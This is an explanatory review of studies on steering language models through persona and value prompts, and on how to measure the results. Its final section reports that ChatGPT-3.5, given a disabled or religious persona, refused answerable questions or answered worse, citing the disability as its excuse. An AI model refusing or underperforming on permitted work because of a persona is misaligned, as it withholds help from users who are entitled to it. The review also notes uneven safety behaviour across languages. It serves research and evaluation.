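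A model whose answers don't change with its persona could score perfectly on the paraphrase and rank-order measures, so those scores mean little unless researchers also report the gain from steering.

### Rewording a persona

New wording can push a model toward one answer whoever it is portraying. Because Zhou and colleagues measure persona effects as differences in log odds, a constant push of this kind cancels out. Their prompts contain a short statement about a person, such as "You accept moderate risk", then a situation and two options. With $z$ as the log odds of option A over option B, the effect of an attribute is

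$$d = z(\text{one value of the attribute}) - z(\text{another value}).$$

For example, a model might choose A with a probability of 73 percent when steered toward a risk-taker's perspective (log odds of 1) and 27 percent when steered toward a cautious person's (log odds of −1). The effect is the difference in log odds, which is 2.

The researchers measured 57 attributes this way, including age, religious belief and sleep quality. The questions covered opinions, decisions and judgements of other people's behaviour. They tested seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each pair made up of a base model and a version of it with further training.

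In one test, they took six of the trained models and checked whether effects measured under one wording predicted the effects under another. The new wording relabelled the parts of the prompt, described the persona in the third person and asked for "the respondent's selection". They scored the predictions $\hat{y}$ against the new effects $y$ with

$$Q^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y-\hat{y})^2}{\sum y^2},$$

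leaving out the weights that balance the attributes and questions. A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting that personas have no effect scores 0.

| | Old effects, unchanged | Old effects, one multiplier | Old effects, separate multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.685 | 0.715 | 0.749 |
| OLMo-3 | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.750 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.730 | 0.792 | 0.814 |
| Qwen3 | 0.279 | 0.810 | 0.826 |
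| Qwen3.5 | 0.751 | 0.762 | 0.779 |
| Tülu 3 | 0.806 | 0.816 | 0.839 |

The middle column multiplies all the old effects by the same number. The last column uses a separate multiplier for each attribute and kind of question. The researchers estimated the multipliers from 181 questions under the new wording and tested them on 45 others.

In five of the six models, the effects measured with the original wording predicted those measured after rewording fairly well without any adjustment. In Qwen3, rewording mostly changed the strength of all the effects together, so a single multiplier corrected most of the error. Using a separate multiplier for each attribute improved the score in every model, and clearly in four, so rewording also changed how much the attributes mattered relative to one another. Even then, 16 to 25 percent of the squared effects remained unexplained. Much of that probably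 comes from changes on individual questions, which a multiplier shared by many questions can't capture.

### Predictable but not portable

The study's main question was whether training changes persona effects in a regular way. In OLMo-3, the first stage of training after the base model strengthened persona effects for 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but weakened the effect of gender on all three question types. In six of the seven pairs, separate multipliers for these changes predicted responses to new questions better than a single multiplier, although the evidence was strong only for OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5. The improvement was also small, cutting the typical error in OLMo-3 by about 4 percent.

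Zhou and colleagues then applied the multipliers learned under the old wording to the reworded prompts, adjusting only the multipliers' overall strength. Newly learned multipliers did better in all six pairs tested. In three of those pairs, the old multipliers did worse than using the same multiplier for every attribute.

Correlating the two sets of multipliers without subtracting the average would have hidden the problem. When both the wording and the examples in the prompt changed, the old and new multipliers had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 by this method, but only 0.15 to 0.63 after subtracting the average. For example, suppose two attributes have multipliers of 1.1 and 0.9 under one wording and 0.9 and 1.1 under another. The two sets of multipliers have a correlation of 0.98 without subtracting the average, even though training strengthened the first attribute and weakened the second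 under one wording and did the reverse under the other.

Other changes did less harm. When only the examples changed, the old pattern still helped in four of the six pairs. In a separate test of 16 attributes, it carried over between five countries named in English prompts, in all five models tested. A researcher who rewrites a persona prompt should therefore measure its effects again, but needn't do so after every edit. In every setting tested, updating the multipliers with 64 questions per attribute gave better typical results than reusing the old ones. This took about 36,700 prompts for each pair of models, which is practical for models of this size.

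These tests used forced choices between two options, and the "rewording" also changed the model's role, asking it to predict what a described person would choose instead of answering as that person. The role change may not be the cause, however, because patterns from prompts with the same role transferred no better in a further test on OLMo-3 and Tülu 3.

### Which wordings are equivalent?

Researchers word persona prompts in many ways. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* draws on 47 earlier papers and distinguishes three formats: telling the model "You are…", asking it to "Think of…", and a short interview in which the person states their background. Each format can describe the person in ordinary words, in labelled categories or through a name, which makes nine types of prompt. The study used two phrasings of each type to separate the effect of the type from the effect of a particular sentence.

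Interviews and names improved the average match with survey answers and reduced the differences in how well the models portrayed the various groups. But "a Hispanic woman" and "Ms. Garcia" aren't exact paraphrases, because the name doesn't establish the person's ethnicity and may also suggest other things, such as her age or class. Some of the difference between the answers could therefore be legitimate. A strict paraphrase test should keep the description of the person fixed and vary only the sentence around it.

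In the study, the models wrote up to 10.5 percent of their self-descriptions and social media profiles for Hispanic personas in a language other than English, although every prompt was in English. For the other racial and ethnic groups, the share was at most 0.8 percent.

### Responsive models and accurate ones

A persona can have a large and stable effect that doesn't resemble any difference between real people. Zhou and colleagues tested this with two-answer questions from OpinionQA. In eight comparisons between versions of a model, they checked whether the version whose answers differed most between personas also best matched human answers. In six of the eight, it was the worse match.

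They scored the match by *cross-entropy*, which heavily penalises a model for giving a low probability to an answer that many people choose. Suppose 60 percent of a group says yes. A model that assigns "yes" a probability of 50 percent has a cross-entropy of 0.69, and one that assigns it 99 percent has a cross-entropy of 1.85. Picking the more responsive version raised cross-entropy by up to 1.41, with the largest increase in Qwen2.5.

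Most of that loss came from overconfidence. The researchers corrected it with temperature scaling, dividing each model's log odds by a constant fitted to human answers. This reduced the loss to at most 0.005 in all eight comparisons. Fitting the constant to human answers to 32 questions worked almost as well as using answers to 84.

Temperature scaling can't correct a model that ranks two groups in the wrong order. Suppose 55 percent of men and 65 percent of women say yes, but a model predicts 99 percent for men and 97 percent for women. Dividing the log odds by 10 changes these predictions to 61 and 59 percent. Both are much closer to the real figures, but the model still predicts that men say yes more often than women.

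On a separate set of questions, the models got the direction of such differences right 57 to 70 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. Two halves of the human respondents agreed on the direction 95 percent of the time, so noise in the survey explains little of the shortfall. After calibration, the persona prompts still matched people better than the same prompts without the attribute. The more responsive version was always the one with further training, which could have caused both the responsiveness and the overconfidence, so the results don't prove that responsiveness itself makes a model less accurate.

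### Other topics and fuller descriptions

An instruction to value equality might change a model's opinions about taxes but not its advice on sharing housework. The 57-attribute study offers indirect evidence on this because it covered three kinds of question. In the five models where separate multipliers helped most, a simpler rule that added one term for the attribute and one for the kind of question captured 71 to 93 percent of the benefit. So the attributes that training strengthened most for opinions tended to be the ones it strengthened most for decisions too. But this evidence is about the effects of training, and a model could fit the rule and still rank its values differently from one topic to the next.

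Other information about the person in the prompt made a much bigger difference. Zhou and colleagues added single traits to full descriptions of invented people, or replaced a trait already there. In base models, a trait then had only 2 to 10 percent of the effect it had on its own, and in the trained Qwen models it had roughly 9 to 13 percent.

The smaller effect may be reasonable, since an extra sentence about someone's attitude to risk shouldn't change much when a description already covers their job, family, habits and beliefs. But the length of the prompt or the position of the new sentence may also have reduced the effect, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. Either way, the effect of a one-line persona is a poor predictor of the same line's effect in a long profile.

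### Steering through the prompt's language

The language of a prompt can itself steer a model. In their 2025 study with the World Values Survey, Liu and colleagues translated their instructions and took the questions from the survey's own translations. These are the average alignment scores of eight models:

| | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| English, no persona | 0.8124 | 0.8408 |
| Local language, no persona | 0.8365 | 0.8608 |
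| English, persona | 0.8357 | 0.8607 |
| Local language, persona | 0.8593 | 0.8771 |

Asking the model questions in Chinese with no persona brought its answers about as close to Chinese opinion as telling it in English to pretend to be from China. Doing both improved the match by 0.047, almost exactly the sum of the two separate gains. Across ten countries, translating the prompt improved the match in over 82 percent of 240 comparisons.

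Models differ widely around this average. For DeepSeek-V3 without a persona, switching to Chinese raised the score from 0.7952 to 0.8471. For GPT-5, switching to German lowered the score by 0.0025 without a persona and raised it by 0.0001 with one.

Durmus and colleagues had earlier found no improvement from translating questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish. They tested only one model and used log-probabilities, whereas Liu and colleagues had the models write percentages. This difference in answer format may explain the disagreement.

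It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from culture. The Chinese respondents answered the questionnaire in Chinese, and if the translation makes one option sound milder than it does in English, it could shift people's and models' answers in the same direction. Scoring the models' Chinese answers against German opinion would show whether using Chinese also improves that match.

### Steering in several languages

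Translation can also change how strongly an instruction steers a model. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) gave eleven models 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, such as a hurricane shelter that makes residents wear tracking wristbands. A judge model rated how far each reply endorsed the restriction, from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse). In English, Romanian and Chinese, the study compared a prompt for "a staunch defender of individual rights" with one for a defender of government authority.

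In English, the two prompts produced average scores 3.10 points apart out of a possible 4, the widest gap of the three languages. Google's Gemma 3 27B was highly steerable in all three. By default it was among the models least willing to accept restrictions, but under the government prompt its score came close to 5. Claude Sonnet 4 was the least steerable and averaged only 2.4 under the government prompt. Its gap was smallest in English, and its answers covered a much wider range in Romanian and Chinese, so an audit in English alone would have overstated its resistance. The researchers suggest that Claude's safety training in English doesn't fully carry over to other languages. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may behave differently.

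The scenarios were machine-translated, and the published examples contain serious errors. In English, the hurricane leaves much of the country "without power", but the Chinese version uses the word for political power instead of electricity. In the Romanian version, the claim that monitoring "deters" criminal activity became a claim that it "causes" it. The researchers translated the scenarios back into English and found high similarity, but this check can miss an error like the Chinese one because both words can be translated as "power".

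Such errors could distort comparisons of default answers, which favoured restrictions more in Chinese and Hindi. They are less likely to explain the difference between Gemma and Claude, since both models received the same translations under both prompts.

### A native speaker in English

Researchers who want a Korean perspective may find it easier to tell a model in English to answer as a native Korean speaker than to work in Korean. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, tested whether the two methods give the same results. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an online advice forum. For each of twelve languages besides English, the models answered every question in that language and, separately, in English as a native speaker of that language. Won and Hu then translated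 the native-language answers into English.

The personas used more words associated with warmth and belonging, but their advice was less concrete, paid less attention to the other person's feelings, and gave users less help with planning what to do. One question concerned a boyfriend who responds to all criticism with "I didn't mean to". GPT-5.5's Korean answer suggested telling him the feedback was meant to help the relationship, while its English answer in the persona of a Korean speaker suggested demanding that he take responsibility.

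Some of the difference in style may come from translation, because the native-language method requires translating both the question and the answer, while the persona method requires neither. But when the models only had to choose between confronting someone, withdrawing and finding a less direct approach, models given a persona still chose confrontation more often and the less direct approach less often. Translating the answer can't have caused this, although translating the question might have.

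The gap between the methods also varied by language. For concreteness and attention to feelings, it was smaller in Japanese, Korean and Chinese than in several European languages. A study that used only personas could therefore find cultural differences that don't appear in native-language answers, or miss ones that do. Won and Hu had no answers from native speakers, so they couldn't determine which method is more faithful.

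### How much should the answers vary?

People aren't perfectly consistent either. Someone who defends free movement may still accept a curfew after an earthquake. The models in the human-rights study likewise accepted restrictions more readily after a natural disaster than during civil unrest. A test that rewarded identical answers in every situation would penalise this distinction, even though many people would make it too.

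People change some of their answers even when a question's wording stays the same, so a human baseline for paraphrases has to account for those changes. Suppose people change 20 percent of their answers when they see the same question again two weeks later, and 23 percent when the second version is reworded. Rewording then adds only about 3 points. A model that never changes its answer to an identical prompt but changes 15 percent of its answers after rewording is more sensitive to wording than these people, even though it changes fewer answers than they do.

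To set a baseline for topics, the same people could rate their values once with work in mind and once with family in mind. The rank correlation between the two sets of ratings would show how much people normally reorder their values between topics. A steered model's correlation should be close to theirs, and a model whose correlation was always 1 would be too rigid.

Randomly assigning bilingual people to answer in German or English would show how much language alone changes people's opinions. Comparing Germans with Americans wouldn't, because they are different people. If bilingual people's opinions hardly depend on the language, then a model told to portray a particular German should give nearly the same answers in both. Many of the models that Liu and colleagues tested would fall short of that standard, because their Chinese and German personas still moved closer to local opinion when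 the prompt's language changed. GPT-5 comes much closer to meeting it, although its answers in two languages could match a country's opinion equally well and still differ from each other. If bilingual people do shift toward German opinion when they answer in German, some of the models' movement would be accurate.

The human-rights study collected ratings from just four graduate students, who each rated 20 scenarios in English. Two students gave the same scenario the same rating only 21 percent of the time. That indicates how much people disagree with one another about these cases, but not how much one person's rating would change if the scenario were reworded or translated.

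## Do steered opinions carry over into choices?

Suppose a company tells its assistant "You value privacy above everything else" and wants to check whether the instruction worked. It could ask the assistant to rank privacy, convenience and profit. It could describe a mother who suspects someone is bullying her son, and ask whether she should read his messages. Or it could ask the assistant to write a data-collection plan for a new running app, without mentioning privacy in the request.

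The assistant might rank privacy first and advise the mother to leave the messages alone, but then write a plan for the app to collect every runner's date of birth, contacts and constant location, and keep them indefinitely. The ranking question contains the word "privacy", and the story about the mother makes the conflict obvious. To protect privacy in the plan, the assistant has to recognise without a hint that it is at stake, and then give up some useful data.

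Economists call what people say they want their *stated preferences*, and what their choices imply their *revealed preferences*. Studies of language models mostly use "revealed" for choices in described dilemmas like the mother's, even though the model only names an action and nobody carries it out. The data-collection plan is closer to the economists' meaning because the company will use it.

### Letting models stay neutral

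*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared stated and revealed rankings of 16 values in 24 models. The values, which include truthfulness, privacy and creativity, come from documents in which Anthropic and OpenAI set out how their models should behave. For the stated ranking, each model answered 1,200 questions, which asked it to choose between the values in every pair, in both orders and five wordings.

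For the revealed ranking, the models chose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas about AI systems, such as one that monitors a clinical trial. Each action has labels for the values that support it. When a model chose an action, those values scored a win and the values behind the other action scored a loss. The researchers turned the wins and losses into a ranking with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation.

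When the models had to pick a side in both the questions about pairs of values and the dilemmas, the correlation varied widely between models. It rose markedly when they could answer "equal" or "it depends" to the questions but still had to choose an action in the dilemmas. For Llama-3.1-405B, it rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. When the models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many of them.

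The researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings. In the questions about pairs, this removed comparisons in which the model had no clear preference and a forced answer would have been mostly noise. But it can also remove nearly all the answers, since 48 to 100 percent of replies to these questions were neutral, depending on the model. At 48 percent, about 620 of the 1,200 answers remain, but at 95 percent only 60 do, and each value appears in seven or eight of them. In the dilemmas, some Mistral models stayed neutral almost every time. A correlation near zero is weak evidence that a model acts against its stated values, because so few choices are left to compare.

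The rules on neutral answers also affect which models appear more consistent. Among 16 models with a published capability score, the more capable ones tended to have rankings that matched better across the two tests when neutral answers were allowed only in the questions about pairs (correlation 0.58). This relationship disappeared when the models had to pick a side in both tests (correlation −0.2).

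The right rules for a test depend on how the model will be used. A chatbot can tell the mother that the answer depends on how serious the bullying is, so a test that forbids this answer misrepresents what users will see. A program that manages a company's data has to either delete a record or keep it, so the forced choice is more realistic for that use.

### Giving a model its own ranking

Mahajan and colleagues then tried to close the gap by steering. They put each model's own stated ranking into its system prompt, with a definition of every value. They told the model to identify the highest-ranked value behind each action and choose the action whose value ranked higher. This raised the correlation for a few small models, such as Ministral-3B and Gemma-3-4B, but lowered it for many others, including the Claude models.

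The obvious conclusion is that the models ignored the prompt or that it confused them. However, the correlation doesn't directly measure whether a model followed the rule. Suppose the prompt ranks privacy first, truthfulness second and care third. In ten invented dilemmas, privacy and care support one action and truthfulness supports the other. In five more, care and truthfulness conflict and privacy isn't involved. These are the values' wins for two models:

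| | Privacy | Truthfulness | Care | Correlation with the prompt's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the rule | 10 of 10 | 5 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 0.5 |
| Breaks the rule in three of the first ten dilemmas | 7 of 10 | 8 of 15 | 7 of 15 | 1 |

The obedient model has the lower correlation because its choices also favor care whenever care and privacy support the same action. The researchers could avoid this problem by counting how often each model chose the action that the rule required. Their result shows that this prompt doesn't reliably make the two rankings agree, but some models may have followed it better than the correlations suggest.

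The prompt also contained the model's own ranking. To test whether a model can take on someone else's priorities, researchers would have to give it a ranking that differs from its default.

Steering may work better with fewer values. Mahajan and colleagues cite *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, a 2025 study by Andy Liu and colleagues. In that study, a system prompt improved the match between models' choices and a target ranking by about 23 percent with three values (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) but only about 4 percent with six values based on OpenAI's guidelines. The task gets harder quickly as values are added, because three values can conflict in 3 pairs, six in 15 and sixteen in 120. But the two sets also contained different values, so the six may have been harder to steer for that reason. The same study found that models favoured "protective" values in forced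 choices but shifted toward "personal" ones when they could answer freely.

An even stranger result came from an earlier study, in which opposing prompts sometimes moved a model's choices in the same direction. Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024), in *DailyDilemmas*, had GPT-4 write 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to eat a dish you dislike because a friend cooked it. They labelled the two actions in each dilemma with the values behind them, then tested whether system prompts could change GPT-4-turbo's choices. In dilemmas about privacy, a prompt favouring privacy and a prompt favouring values such as transparency both made the model choose privacy more often. Prompts for and against a principle about not trying to change people's minds also moved its choices in the same direction as each other.

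This apparent failure rests on very few choices. By default, GPT-4-turbo's choices in the privacy dilemmas counted six times for privacy or confidentiality and eight times for the opposing values, so one or two different decisions could have reversed the balance. The prompt for transparency may also have drawn the model's attention to the privacy of the people involved. A placebo prompt that discussed the conflict without taking a side would help test this explanation. GPT-4-turbo is also an old model.

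### Matching statements with actions

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, matched the two kinds of answer more closely. They combined 12 countries and 11 topics into 132 settings, such as health in Nigeria, and used 56 of Schwartz's values in each. They first asked a model whether it agreed with a value in that setting. Separately, they asked it to choose between two first-person actions, one expressing the value and one going against it. For social power in the health setting, one action was to decide which doctors the whole family would visit and make sure the family complied.

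The seven models' statements and choices conflicted in 14 to 19 percent of the 7,392 combinations of value and setting. That sounds fairly consistent, but the models agreed with most values in both tests, so many matches come easily. Shen and colleagues therefore also report the *F1 score*, which is

$$F_1 = \frac{2b}{2b + m},$$

where $b$ is the number of times a model rejected the value in both tests and $m$ is the number of conflicts. Cases where the model accepted the value both times don't count.

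| | Conflicts | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 15% | 0.56 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19% | 0.18 |

The two models look similar on the first measure and very different on the second. The published figures imply that GPT-3.5 said it rejected the value in roughly 21 percent of cases but chose the action against it in only about 3 percent. Its choices were close to those of a model that always picks the action expressing the value, whatever it said. Shen and colleagues estimate that random answers would score about 0.3, so GPT-4o-mini's statements predict its choices to some extent.

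Some of the conflicts may also come from the actions, which a language model wrote. When people from the relevant cultures checked a sample of 90, they judged 88 percent correct. In one supposed conflict, a model rejected social power at work but chose to delegate tasks and hold a team to its deadlines, as many managers who dislike having power over others do.

The prompts named a country and a topic but didn't specify which values the model should hold, so the experiment shows how well an unsteered model's statements predict its choices. A value prompt might strengthen that connection, or it might change the statements without changing the choices.

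### Personas and tasks

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found that personas change models' choices. They had models choose which of two tasks to complete, such as a maths problem or a writing request. From many such choices, they calculated how strongly a model favoured each task. Gemma-3-27B's preferences as an evil character correlated slightly negatively (−0.15) with its preferences as an ordinary assistant.

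The researchers also looked for a direction in the model's activations that predicted these preferences. They estimated it using only the ordinary assistant, then added it to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Averaged over six personas, Gemma chose a given task about 95 percent of the time when the direction was added to the activations for that task, and about 5 percent when it was subtracted. The method could even make the evil character choose helpful tasks. Without a persona, a random direction of the same strength had no effect.

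This is good evidence that one internal direction controls choices under quite different personas, but weaker evidence that a value carries over from words to choices. The direction favours whichever task the researchers apply it to, so it doesn't represent a particular value such as privacy. The persona prompts also often described the preferences that the test measured. The mathematician's prompt, for example, described a character who would rather solve one hard problem than write a thousand words of prose, so a model that picks the maths problem is largely following the prompt.

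The method also worked only on Gemma. On the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, the corresponding direction predicted preferences but didn't steer choices comparably. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist instead of prompting it, a direction learned from the ordinary assistant had almost no relation to the sadist's preferences.

### When the prompt doesn't describe the behaviour

A harder test measures behaviour that the persona prompt doesn't mention. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) told models to be agreeable and gave them a personality questionnaire. The models also answered moral dilemmas, first alone and then after hearing that the user disagreed. Agreeable people tend to conform more, so a model with an agreeable persona should change its answers more often.

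The persona strongly raised the agreeableness scores (a regression coefficient of 3.95) but had no detectable effect on conformity (0.03, p = 0.67). The two coefficients come from different scales, so their sizes aren't directly comparable. The persona may still have been more than superficial, because an agreeable person responding to a written moral dilemma could keep the same opinion and express it more kindly. A test that also scored the tone of the replies could detect that.

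In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) used a game in which players chose a potion, guessed its recipe and found out whether they were right. Over 144 rounds, players could keep making a potion they knew or try a new one. The 175 human players gradually learned several recipes and practised them in turn. GPT-5 chose easy potions more often than people did and kept returning to the same one. It did better than people while it could choose its own goals, but its performance fell sharply in a surprise test on all the recipes.

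The researchers then told GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to act as the human participants, explaining that these were university students and describing the conditions of the experiment. This had little effect on most measures. Gemini switched potions more often, to the point that it became less repetitive than people. However, the researchers didn't mention a value such as curiosity in the prompt or describe how students play such games. The result is a reason to be cautious about using models to simulate participants in an experiment, but it doesn't show whether telling the models to value learning would have changed how they played.

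### Are choices in a test any better?

Some researchers respond to results like these by arguing that statements should not count at all. Their argument has roughly three premises:

1. The purpose of measuring steerability is to find out how a model will behave in use.
2. A model's statements about values are a poor guide to that behaviour.
3. Its choices in a test are a good guide.

If all three are true, a steerability score should use choices alone.

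Whether it is enough to measure a model's stated opinions depends on what the model is for. If a researcher has a model fill in a survey as a rural conservative, the researcher needs only the answers, and it doesn't matter how the same model would plan a running app. The same is true of a tool that drafts speeches for politicians. The argument for testing choices too is much stronger for assistants that make purchases, write plans or handle records on someone's behalf.

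There is evidence that a model's statements are a poor guide to its choices, but it is uneven. Llama-3.1-405B's correlation of 0.7 is fairly high, and it was 0.2 only when the questions forbade neutral answers. People don't always act on their values either. Shen and colleagues took the name of their study from research on people who, for example, care about the environment but don't recycle. A model that portrays a particular person should therefore reproduce that person's lapses. Someone who says privacy matters most may still accept every cookie, and a persona that never accepted cookies would portray that person less accurately.

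The claim that test choices are a good guide is the weakest of the three. A model that answers "Action 1" to a dilemma is still only producing text about a situation that doesn't exist. Unlike the running-app request, the dilemma also usually makes clear which considerations conflict.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether such choices predict other behavior. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, chose between outcomes such as government policies or saving the lives of people from different countries. Their choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to some of them predicted the rest with 94 percent accuracy. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won.

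If the rankings worked as motives, the models should have written better when the prize was an outcome they had ranked highly. Judges who couldn't see the prize preferred the entries written for highly ranked outcomes 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Entries written after an appeal to try hard beat entries written without one in 76.8 percent of comparisons, so the models were capable of writing better.

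*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap between one-off choices and strategic games. Every model gave the environment a high weight in one-off choices designed to measure preferences, but the weights estimated from the games were substantially lower. A model can therefore make consistent choices in one test and still weigh the same concerns differently in another.

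Still, values sometimes affect work on a task. In Zhou and Ackerman's competition, entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5 percent of comparisons with entries that had no sponsor. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that when an agent task led to a donation, the recipient affected how long models persisted. The two studies measured different outcomes, writing quality and persistence, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. Both concern values the models already had, so they don't show whether a value added by a prompt would have the same effect.

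### Testing a value in a task

None of these studies steers a model toward a value and then scores a practical task in which that value is never mentioned. The running app shows what such a test could look like. Researchers would give the request for a data-collection plan to the same model under four system prompts and count the kinds of personal data in each plan. The numbers here are invented:

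| System prompt | Kinds of personal data collected |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| "You enjoy gardening" | 12 |
| "You value privacy above everything else" | 11 |
| "Collect as little personal data as possible" | 4 |

The gardening prompt is a placebo. The last prompt serves the same purpose as the appeal for effort in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, because it shows how far the plan can change when the model is told exactly what to do. In this example, the privacy prompt produced one eighth of the possible reduction. Without the last row, a change from 12 to 11 could equally mean that the app needs nearly all of that data.

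The researchers would need many such tasks, since a model may protect privacy in an app but not in a hiring form. They would also need to check that each plan still does its job, because a plan can collect less data by leaving out features. To judge whether the model accurately portrays someone who values privacy highly, they would need plans written by people who do. Those people might well ask for nine kinds of data, and a model's plan with only four would then exaggerate their concern for privacy.

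## What else changes when a model is steered?

Telling an assistant to value privacy may also make it more formal, more reluctant to answer, or worse at arithmetic. A score for privacy alone would miss these changes. Chang and colleagues plot the starting text, the user's goal and the output as points in one space. They then split the distance between the output and the goal into a part along the direction the user asked for and a part at right angles to it.

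Suppose a text scores 0.5 on reading difficulty and 0.5 on formality. A user wants it harder to read but equally formal, so the goal is (0.8, 0.5). The model's rewrite lands at (0.7, 0.7). The *steering error* is the straight-line distance from output to goal:

$$\sqrt{(0.8-0.7)^2 + (0.5-0.7)^2} = 0.22.$$

The text was supposed to move 0.3 in the requested direction but moved only 0.2, so its *miscalibration* is $0.1/0.3 = 0.33$. It also moved 0.2 sideways, ending 0.28 from where it started. The sideways movement divided by that total distance is its *off-axis share*, $0.2/0.28 = 0.71$, which Chang and colleagues call "orthogonality".

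The off-axis share is the sine of the angle between the requested direction and the direction the text actually moves. If a text moves as far perpendicular to the requested direction as along it, the angle is 45 degrees and the share is 0.71, not 0.5.

The off-axis share can also be high when the model changes only what the user asked for, but in the wrong proportions. If a user asks for 0.6 more difficulty and 0.2 more formality, and the model adds 0.4 of each, the off-axis share is 0.45.

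### Rewriting texts

Chang and colleagues tested rewriting with four attributes that simple rules can score: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They took 64 texts from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and screen synopses, and set 32 goals for each, or 2,048 in all. Each goal required changing three of the four attributes. They used prompts such as "make this slightly more formal", with "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones.

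Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest median off-axis share, at 0.718. A step in a random direction in four dimensions would typically score about 0.91, by a rough calculation that ignores the edges of the space. The model did better than random, but its typical rewrite was still about 46 degrees off the requested direction. Larger and newer models came closer to the requested distance but drifted off-axis nearly as much as the others. The models tested, which included GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, date from 2025 or earlier.

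Some of the drift followed patterns in ordinary prose. When Llama-3.3-70B was prompted for a harder text with no mention of formality, the text usually became more formal too. Steering error was also larger for requests that went against this pattern, such as harder but less formal (0.535), than for requests that matched it (0.404).

Changing the prompt helped little, even when the researchers told the model to leave everything else alone. Generating several rewrites and keeping the one closest to the goal worked better. With four attempts, Llama-3.1-8B reached a median off-axis share of 0.673, better than any larger model did with one. But each doubling of attempts cut the median steering error by at most 0.031.

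The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for good outputs, in this case for landing near the goal. This experiment used only difficulty and formality, and each request changed one of them:

| Llama-3.1-8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Off-axis share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
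| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained to reduce off-axis share only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training cut the steering error by more than half and miscalibration by more than two thirds, but the off-axis share rose slightly. The low off-axis share before training is partly misleading, because the model had copied the source text unchanged in 13 percent of cases, which counts as no drift. The last row shows the same weakness in the measure, since a model can score almost perfectly on side effects while missing the goal by more than if it had done nothing.

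Chang and colleagues also report that, before training, requests that oppose the usual link between difficulty and formality had a higher off-axis share than the easier requests that follow it. Training closed this gap, mainly by raising the share for the easier requests from 0.216 to 0.322. The share for opposing requests fell only slightly, from 0.330 to 0.317.

### From formality to values

These four attributes are stylistic, so the results are not evidence about steering toward values such as equality or tradition. Applying the method to values would require several changes.

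A formula can count syllables, but values have to be scored with a questionnaire or a judge, and errors in those scores look like side effects. Suppose steering raises the target value by exactly 0.3 and leaves ten others unchanged, but each of the ten scores has a random error of about 0.05. Together these errors amount to an apparent sideways movement of about 0.16, so the model gets an off-axis share of 0.47 even though only the target value changed. Repeating the measurement without steering would show how much of the share is noise.

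Values also have no natural unit. Chang and colleagues rescaled each attribute so that the middle 95 percent of their texts ran from 0 to 1, and a study of values could similarly rescale each value using its spread among people. Such a study also has no source text, so it has to use the model's default answers, or its answers to a placebo prompt, as the starting point. Some values tend to go together in people, so the goal should include the linked changes that a faithful portrayal requires.

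A space made only of values would not capture changes in a model's skills, conduct or writing quality, so these need separate tests.

### Reasoning

In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) gave four models 24 sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, law, medicine and programming. The models answered as each of 19 personas, including "a religious person", "a woman" and "a lifelong Republican". The researchers used three wordings of the persona instruction and ran each three times. As a control, they told the models to answer as "a human", and the results did not differ significantly from giving no persona.

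ChatGPT-3.5 scored more than 35 percent lower with the persona of a physically disabled person or a religious person than with the persona of "a human". With the religious persona, its accuracy on college chemistry fell by 69 percent. The personas of a man, a woman and a Caucasian person caused no significant drop. When the researchers asked directly, the same model's answer was that disability has nothing to do with mathematical ability.

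For the disabled persona, 58 percent of the errors were refusals to answer, often with the disability as the excuse. The rest were ordinary mistakes, which a user would find much harder to notice. Telling the model not to make stereotypical assumptions had little or no effect.

One of the three instructions told the model to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", which encouraged it to guess how able each person was. This explains why the model's performance varied with the persona, but not why a religious persona made it worse at chemistry. A prompt that asked only for the persona's opinions might reduce performance less.

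GPT-4-Turbo was the least affected of the four models, but Gupta and colleagues still count 42 percent of its personas as biased. A persona qualified if it produced a significant drop on even one of the 24 datasets. If each dataset had a 2.5 percent chance of producing such a drop by accident, about 46 percent of personas would qualify even if personas had no real effect. The researchers' test may have been stricter than that, but the 42 percent is much weaker evidence of bias than the large drops in ChatGPT-3.5.

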